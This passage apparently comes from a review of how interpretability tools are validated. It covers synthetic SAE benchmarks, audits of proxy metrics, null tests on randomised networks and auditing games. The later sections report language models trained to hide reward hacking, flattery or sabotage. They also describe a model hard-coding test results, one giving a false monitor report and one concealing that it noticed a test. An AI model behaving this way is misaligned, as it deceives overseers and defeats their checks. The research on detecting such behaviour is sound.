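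They next trained BeFOND on activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), and compared it with other SAEs on two proxy metrics. Sparse probing measures how well the best one or few latents detect a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its language. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND had an accuracy of 0.789 in single-latent probing, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same amount of data. On RAVEL it scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary SAEs trained on that amount. BeFOND also beat Google's published Gemma Scope SAE with the same number of latents on both metrics, although that SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens.

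This is the best evidence so far that success on SynthSAEBench can carry over to a language model, but it covers only one method, and the same team ran both tests. Inventors might never publish a method that wins on synthetic data but loses on Gemma. The advantage also shrank when the probes could use five latents, and the ranking of the methods on other probing measures changed with dictionary width.

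BeFOND and ConSDL both choose latents by a more elaborate procedure than an ordinary encoder, and both recover planted features better. These results also cast doubt on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion, based on Matching Pursuit, that more expressive ways of choosing latents can easily overfit, and that this might explain why simple encoders are hard to beat. The problem may be specific to the greedy way Matching Pursuit picks one latent at a time.

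Choi and colleagues used a different proxy, consistency, which they measured by training each method several times from different random starting points and comparing the resulting dictionaries. In their synthetic tests, consistency correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the planted directions. On vision and language models, ConSDL's dictionaries were 17.6 per cent more consistent than the average of six SAE designs.

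The correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because Choi and colleagues calculated it over all methods and settings together. When a setting is hard, every method tends to be both less accurate and less consistent, and this alone would produce a high correlation. But on a real model, researchers need to compare methods in a single setting. A method can also be consistently wrong, for example by merging the same two features in every run.

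### Checking the proxies against planted features

Every claim that scores on planted features predict results on a language model relies on some proxy metric for the language model. In May 2026, Chanin examined six of SAEBench's proxy metrics and found serious problems with two.

For part of this audit, he rebuilt three of the metrics on SynthSAEBench, where the correct answer is known. He trained 35 SAEs across five designs and seven sparsity levels, and added a perfect dictionary with 4,096 of the planted directions and their exact firings. A good metric should rank the perfect dictionary first and generally give better scores to SAEs with higher MCC or F1.

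One of the metrics is spurious correlation removal (SCR). On a language model, the tester first trains a probe for a person's profession on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so the probe may rely on gender. The tester then removes the latents most associated with gender, usually ten, and measures how much of the bias disappears. If the SAE has isolated gender in a few latents, removing them should eliminate most of the bias. In Chanin's synthetic version, planted features take the place of profession and gender.

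SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's rank correlation with MCC was 0.65 when the tester removed 10 latents, but −0.64 when the tester removed 500. A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary uses only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so a tester who removes 500 also removes hundreds of unrelated ones.

Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the generator. The correlation for SCR with ten latents was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, 0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired one and a half times as often. He argues that noise from the choice of tasks can't explain this variation, but much of it could be due to each variant having only five trained SAEs. A random ordering of five items has a 5 in 120 chance of giving a correlation of at least 0.90. When Chanin included the perfect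 dictionary and three deliberately damaged SAEs, the correlations ranged only from 0.13 to 0.64. SCR's low ranking of the perfect dictionary is stronger evidence against it than the variation in correlations.

The second problematic metric, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing the latents for one profession leaves probes for other professions intact. At its usual setting, its correlation with MCC was −0.03. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the probes could use 16 latents and the concepts involved at least one feature that the SAE had room for. But it could not distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. On single features, almost every trained SAE had a probing accuracy above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

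These conclusions depend on SynthSAEBench, whose realism is uncertain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defended the generator partly by pointing to its agreement with SAEBench, and Chanin then used the generator to judge SAEBench. When SCR ranks a perfect dictionary too low, the problem may be SCR or the synthetic task. In a language model, gender might be spread over many latents, in which case removing many of them could make sense. Chanin notes that his results on one synthetic model may not hold for others.

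Other parts of the audit use real language models, so they don't have this weakness. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and measured their scores repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both problematic metrics declined as training went on. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR declined even at its usual setting. Unless training was making the SAEs worse, these scores were misleading.

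He also found that the metrics agree only about large differences. For four SAEs of clearly different kinds, the rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44. For four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average was 0.08, and on several metrics a different SAE scored best in each of three training runs. This makes it hard to test whether SynthSAEBench can detect small improvements, because noise in the language-model metrics makes those improvements difficult to confirm.

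BeFOND's advantages on Gemma are large enough that this criticism doesn't apply to them. Chanin estimates that a difference of about 0.004 is reliable for both single-latent probing and RAVEL's overall score, and BeFOND led by 0.015 on probing and 0.079 on RAVEL. But the probing result doesn't show that BeFOND's directions are better, because sparse probing uses only the latents' activations. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma SAE among its latents, the five-latent probing score didn't change. RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, so RAVEL does depend on the directions. But RAVEL requires a real language model to edit, so Chanin could not check it against planted features.

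## What tests on systems with nothing to find add

A planted test mainly measures what a method misses. A null test uses a system with nothing to find, so anything the method reports is a false positive. Neuroscientists could use a dead fish for this, but a suitable neural network is harder to find because even one with random weights processes its input.

### The salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it which emotion each person must have been feeling. They then analysed the scans as they would a human volunteer's, looking for voxels whose signal differed between the photographs and rest.

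The analysis tested 8,064 voxels and counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. At this threshold, chance alone should produce about eight false positives. Sixteen is not surprising either, because neighbouring voxels in blurred images tend to pass together. If the tests had been independent, the probability of at least one false positive would have been

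$$1 - 0.999^{8064} \approx 0.9997$$

Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, one limiting the family-wise error rate and the other limiting the expected share of false findings among those reported. No voxels remained active under either correction, even with a permitted error rate of 25 per cent.

Many researchers at the time did not correct for multiple comparisons. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 fMRI studies in the 2008 volumes of *NeuroImage*, of which 193 had made the correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 studies had. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

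A single scan can show that an analysis can produce a false finding, but not how often it does. One of the two corrections relied on random field theory, and it worked on the salmon's voxels. Eklund and colleagues needed millions of analyses of scans from resting people to show that the same theory lets through far too many false clusters.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to image classifiers. If a saliency map explains a network's decision, it should change when the network changes. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. A map that looks the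 same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't explain how the images relate to those labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

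For some other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the input. In its maps, a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised many layers. The correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

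A linear model shows why this happens. Suppose the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The gradient for pixel $i$ is $w_i$, so a model with random weights gives a gradient map of pure noise. Multiplying by the input gives $w_i x_i$, which is zero at black pixels whatever the weights are and tends to be large at bright ones. A white digit on a black background therefore stays visible in a random model's map, although the signs within the digit are random. A viewer could easily believe that the model had recognised the digit.

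### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the equivalent test on SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three randomised versions of each:

- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
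- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input).

They also included a control in which they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 latents from each. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model, wrote a description of each latent from the passages that activated it most. It then used the description to predict whether marked words in a set of examples activated the latent. The study treated better predictions as a sign that the latent was more interpretable.

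On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions were also much closer to the trained model than the control was on standard measures of reconstruction. On the smallest models, the randomised versions had lower description scores, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

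The latents themselves were less alike than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of the activation falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to one token, and 3 bits for a latent that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant people at a tennis club or Asics shoes. Another, from a randomised version, fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions well.

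So a simple calculation could reveal a difference that the average score did not show. Heap and colleagues show that a high average description score is poor evidence that SAEs have learned anything from trained models. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs had missed most planted features in synthetic data, also randomised parts of the SAE while leaving the language model unchanged. They trained SAEs normally on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then trained three restricted versions for comparison. In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random initial direction, and the SAE learns only when to use it. In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate a latent, and the SAE learns only the latent's threshold and direction. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions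 may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. With the baseline first, the headline scores are 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing on RAVEL. But each comparison uses the baseline that did best on that measure, which was the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma were as follows.

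| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction at the permitted limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ can be any direction at right angles to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature. Training can therefore point $u$ at the feature and give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly. That is right, but a similarity of 0.6 may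 be quite enough to do well on these measures.

Their further tests support the same conclusion. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. With completely frozen directions and the same kind of random start, it was 0.562. RAVEL averages an edit's success with its lack of side effects, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Freezing the directions therefore removed most of the SAE's advantage over an edit that does nothing.

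On Llama, the trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 for editing, and one frozen SAE that reconstructed nothing scored 0.485. The baselines came close to the trained SAEs there mainly because the trained SAEs were barely better than no edit.

The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for probing, because probing ignores the latents' directions. It still reached 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues argue convincingly that among more than 70,000 latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the probe picks the best one. The salmon study had the same problem with voxels.

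With three training runs per version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so it is too strong to say that the largely random SAEs "match" them. Still, largely random SAEs can get a surprisingly large share of the usual scores, which is enough to support the paper's main conclusion that these scores can't be used to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

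### A p-value from randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns comparisons of this kind into a statistical test. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and scores each result in the same way, for example by a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the observed one}}{B + 1}$$

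With 20 copies, if no null score is as high as the observed one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The extra 1 stands for the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of 21 interchangeable networks, each with a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. A single null score as high as the observed one would raise the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 copies, the p-value would still be just under 0.05 (5/101) with four such scores.

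The paper applies this test to linear probes, using 100 randomised copies each time. In BERT, an early language model, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, outperformed probes on the copies only in the middle layers.

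A third experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the copies kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the later blocks. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained blocks ended up about 25 standard deviations above them. The improvement was modest, so much of the geography was already in the word vectors, but the later layers almost certainly contributed something.

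Testing each layer separately brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. BERT has 12 layers, so the simplest correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which takes at least 239 randomised copies. A method that needs fewer copies comes from the permutation test in fMRI, which records only the largest cluster after each shuffle. The researcher can likewise record only the best layer of each network and compare BERT's best layer with those of the copies. Twenty copies are then enough to test whether any layer stands out.

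Randomising all the weights is only one option, and other nulls answer different questions.

| Null | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Did training produce the result? |
| Later blocks random, embeddings trained | Word vectors | Do the later layers add anything? |
| One block reset | What the other blocks learned | Does the result depend on this block's training? |
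| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | Is the result tied to individual neurons? |
| Checkpoint from partway through training | What the network had learned by then | Did the result appear later? |
| Shuffled labels | Network and activations | Could a probe get this score by fitting noise? |

A null can also be useless for a particular method. For example, rotating the activations tests claims about single neurons but not claims about linear probes, because a probe's direction can rotate with the activations and the probe will work just as well.

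Researchers can randomise a model's weights in several ways. Heap and colleagues found that models with re-randomised weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model before training did, perhaps because their weights had the same overall size as the trained ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that the outcome of such checks depends on how the researcher randomises the weights.

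### What a finding in a random network means

The salmon's brain could not respond to the photographs, so every active voxel was an error. A random transformer is different, because it still processes the text. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random layer that multiplies its input by $W$ then produces

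$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues' experiments with small random networks suggest that the structure can survive these steps and that the networks may even make their inputs look sparser.

An SAE that finds a latent for "trainers" in a random transformer therefore describes the activations correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had learned the concept. Heap and colleagues' control is a closer equivalent of the salmon because its input vectors had no stable connection with words, and its description scores were near chance.

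This makes the result less damning for SAEs than the comparison with a dead fish suggests, but the result is still a serious problem for anyone who uses an SAE to find out what a model learned in training. In the chess experiment, SAEs did far better on a trained network than on a random one, which shows that the test can separate the two when the features don't come almost directly from the input. Heap and colleagues point out that in language a concept often corresponds to a rare word, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or easy to read from the input.

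A trained and a random network can also tie because the measure misses a difference between them. Adebayo and colleagues would have drawn a different conclusion about integrated gradients if they had looked only at unsigned maps, and the description scores did not reflect the difference between single-word latents and more abstract ones. A researcher who gets a tie should check whether the findings differ before blaming the method. Until somebody finds such a difference, though, the original score doesn't support a claim about learning.

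Beating a null isn't conclusive either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compared the latents of SAEs on two Pythia models with four nulls. In each of four settings, between 605 and 1,453 latents cleared the threshold. The researchers then intervened on the 150 highest-ranked latents in each setting, using separate text, to test whether they had the expected effects. In one run, the selected latents scored 0.46 on this test, compared with 0.07 for control latents that fired about equally often. Clearing the nulls was a useful sign, but it didn't guarantee that a latent would pass the intervention test.

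### Methods that pass by saying nothing

A method that never reports anything passes every null test that counts false findings. Less extreme versions of this are a real risk, because the easiest way to avoid false findings is to make the threshold stricter. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the simplest correction would require a p-value below about 0.000006. A weak but real response in a living brain would usually miss that cutoff, and Bennett and colleagues warn that the strictest corrections miss the most real responses.

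Suppose a circuit search reports 30 components in a typical random network, and its developers raise the threshold until it reports none in any of 20 random networks. That result is impressive if the search still finds 80 of the 100 components in a planted circuit, but it means very little if the search now finds only 5.

The saliency tests have a different loophole. They require the map to change when the weights change, so a program could pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests by using the weights to seed a random number generator and drawing a meaningless pattern. An image with a planted object would expose the program, because the pattern would cover the object only by chance.

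## Language models trained to contain a known hidden behaviour

Many people hope that interpretability tools will reveal whether a language model has a fault that it doesn't disclose when asked. To test tools for this, researchers train a full-size language model to have a secret goal, habit or piece of knowledge, and usually also to deny having it. Investigators who don't know the secret then look for it. Researchers call this an auditing game. It is a hybrid test, like planting spikes in a real brain recording, because the researchers know what they added but not what else the network contains.

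### One model with a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since this result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. People also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

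Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore replaced the people with an agent, a language model that works through a long task using tools. The agent could chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this in chat. A single agent won the game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. The rate rose to 42 per cent when many agents worked in parallel and the researchers pooled their findings.

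Bricken and colleagues describe interpretability tools and a search engine for the target's training data as key to winning the game. This is encouraging for interpretability, but the result comes from one model with one hidden goal. Bricken and colleagues also used the game while developing the agent, and they warn that its results there may therefore be unrepresentative. The search engine might lead an investigator to the training data that planted the goal, and winning that way would show little about reading a network's activations.

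### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had supposedly shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

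The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every target model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the target. The most helpful tools used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts for the target and returned all the responses, without using the network's internals. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent.

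Five other tools read or changed the target's activations. One used SAEs. Another was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. A third used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two steered the target, one towards honesty and the other towards disclosing its behaviour. The average effect of these five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

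| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average effect of the five tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | up 6.7 points, from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent |
| Conversations | Milder | less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | down 3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so these effects nearly cancel out overall. Much of the harm came from steering towards honesty, which lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Models steered this way often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. The other four tools average about 38 or 39 per cent, slightly better than chat alone. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the best of them. SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any of the four groups.

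SAEs did make a clear difference in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, involving a model that was sceptical about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because the active latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those subjects. But activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and two of the prompt-writing tools in 15. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so even the 8 successes may somewhat overstate how much SAEs help.

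A low success rate doesn't always mean the tool failed. Another model wrote the expected test results directly into its code when given impossible programming problems. SAEs found a good clue, latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might well have followed this clue. AuditBench therefore measures how much a tool helps a particular investigator, and its results could change with better agents even if the tool stays the same.

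The scoring also ignores false discoveries, so an agent with one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks. Because all 56 models contain a planted behaviour, an agent is never wrong to assume there is something to find. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are also among the first faults anyone would guess.

Tests on a smaller set of models produced a similar ranking of tools. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word for which the model gives hints, an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the user's gender. They gave each tool's output to a smaller language model and asked it to guess the secret. SAEs and the logit lens consistently improved its guesses, but methods that only sampled text from the secret-keeping model worked better.

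An SAE produces far too many active latents to show an auditor, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them with a score that search engines use in a similar form to find distinctive words. For latent $f$,

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average activation at the chosen positions in the prompt and $d_f$ measures how often it is active overall. At equal strength, a latent that is active 1 per cent of the time scores about 6.6 times as high as one that is active half the time. This selection is part of what the test measures. With a different formula, the same SAE might have given the auditor better or worse clues.

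### Does the planting give the secret away?

The usual way to plant a behaviour is narrow fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on data about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can leave a trace in the network that has little to do with how the model uses what it learned. Of the 33 models they examined, 20 had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six had been trained to keep a word secret, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

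They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the subject of the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one middle-layer activation from the other and took the average over all the texts:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

Changes that vary from text to text should largely cancel in this average, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuning added regardless of what the model reads.

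To interpret this shift, Minder and colleagues inserted it into a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. At the most revealing of the five positions, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning. They also added a multiple of the shift to the model's activations during ordinary conversations. When they asked the model trained to favour cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about coffee for cat lovers.

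An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 30 of the 33 models, or 91 per cent. An agent with 50 prompts but without the results reached 39 per cent, and one that saw the results but sent no prompts reached 82 per cent. The top two grades required more specific findings. The agent with the results earned one of these grades for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without them.

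The most likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by leaning towards baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the shift. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}$$

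All three models in this experiment then became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse at ordinary text, but its activations had moved so far from the original that other replacements of this kind did similar damage.

This is a serious problem for auditing games because ordinary training uses much more varied data. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after broad fine-tuning on conversations. A tool could therefore do extremely well on planted models by detecting the constant shift, but find nothing in a commercial model.

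The researchers tried to weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding only 4,000 ordinary documents to the 40,000 about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 ordinary documents, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising the general subject. With 80,000, steered text was almost as unrelated to the false facts as unsteered text, although some tokens related to the subject still remained in one model.

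Adding unrelated documents to the training data can also weaken the planted behaviour. The Llama model lost its traces with just 4,000 added documents, but it learned the false facts less well, and the other two models had a milder version of the same problem. If a tool fails on a model trained with a lot of ordinary data, the tool may have depended on the artificial trace, or the model may contain less of the planted behaviour. The tester has to measure both the trace and the behaviour. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to learn.

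The AuditBench results are consistent with the same problem. AuditBench's white-box tools, which use activations, helped only with models that had learned from documents and received the milder training. For the other kind of model, half of the training conversations were ordinary. But the prompt-writing tools also worked much better on document-trained models, so those models may be easier to audit with any tool. Minder and colleagues isolated the shift by comparing the model with its original version, which the white-box tools in AuditBench did not do.

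Cywiński and colleagues knew about the problem, so for the hidden word and the user's gender they added ten times as many unrelated conversations as relevant ones to the training data. SAEs and the logit lens still helped. If the mixing worked as well as it did for Minder and colleagues, this result is better evidence for those tools than success on a model trained without the unrelated conversations.

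We can also reasonably expect to find the hidden word in the activations, since the model needs it to produce hints. An earlier study of the same game, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), applied the logit lens while a model was giving hints for "smile". The probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. A model that was only biased towards a subject on all texts would not need to represent it at that moment, so a tester can partly separate the two explanations by checking when and where the signal appears.

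### What the investigators already know

The investigators in these games know that the model has something planted in it, and often what kind of thing it is. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that the model had a secret word, or that it knew the user's gender. The gender task had only two possible answers. Someone auditing a new commercial model doesn't know whether it has a hidden fault.

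A test can overstate how reliable a tool's flags are, because hidden goals may be rarer in real models than in the test. Suppose a tool flags 90 per cent of models with a hidden goal and 10 per cent of models without one. If every model in a test has a hidden goal, every flag is correct. But if only 10 of 1,000 real models have one, the tool will correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8 per cent, will be correct.

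One game did include models without a planted fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic and two of which had not. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. He used transcripts from an automated agent that tested the models' behaviour, not interpretability tools, so the result doesn't measure how well those tools work. It does show that such a game is practical, but two benign models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate. A method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

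Even the benign models had faults. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor rated both as somewhat suspicious. The same difficulty affects the scoring in AuditBench, because Llama has quirks of its own. An agent that reports one of these instead of the planted behaviour gets no credit, even though it has found something real.

A network may also store a planted behaviour differently from a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and the planted behaviour belongs to that role. They say that faults which emerge in ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network and so be harder to find. This is plausible, but the opposite is also possible. A habit developed over long training could be a prominent part of the network, whereas fine-tuning might add only a small correction near the output.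 Success on planted models does not show which is more common.

### Behaviours that nobody planted for a test

Censored Chinese language models provide a rare comparison because the researchers who studied them wrote no training data for the behaviour. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the relevant knowledge. The researchers assembled 90 questions and more than 1,500 true facts. They extracted the facts from an uncensored model's answers and checked them with another.

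One test in the censorship study was to detect false answers. Linear probes trained on unrelated examples of true and false statements were about as accurate as asking the censored model to classify its own answer, and they took less compute. Both methods came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. These results broadly agree with the planted tests, where tools that read activations were often useful but seldom better than the best ways of questioning the model. The agreement is loose because the censorship study tested probes for false statements, not SAEs that had to reveal an unknown secret.

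Censorship is also an imperfect example of a natural behaviour. The developers trained it into the models on purpose, so it is in a sense planted, but they weren't designing a test. The answer key records what is true rather than what the model knows, so some of the false answers may be due to ignorance.

A comparison using natural language autoencoders comes closer to an open-ended audit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a game with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data, which removes one of the doubts about the earlier result by Bricken and colleagues.

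Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output, a behaviour nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. This is the most direct evidence that a tool that does well on models with planted behaviours can also find unplanted ones in a production model. But these are case studies, and without a full list of the model's hidden behaviours, nobody can say how many the tool missed.

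Individual descriptions can also be wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recreate the activation. Suppose a description correctly mentions a nurse asking about a drug but wrongly adds that she lives in Ohio. If the reconstruction depends mainly on the nurse and the drug, the error about Ohio will hardly affect the score. High explained variance in an SAE is misleading for much the same reason.

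Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore tested such autoencoders on auditing tasks instead. These included recognising when a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer and catching a model that had silently made something up. Performance on every test improved early in training, but long training sometimes made it worse. Since the autoencoders are trained on reconstruction, a developer who judged progress by reconstruction alone could train them past the point where they were most useful. Bazzani and Mossing also developed extensions that reduced the number of false claims.

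### How far laboratories rely on these tools

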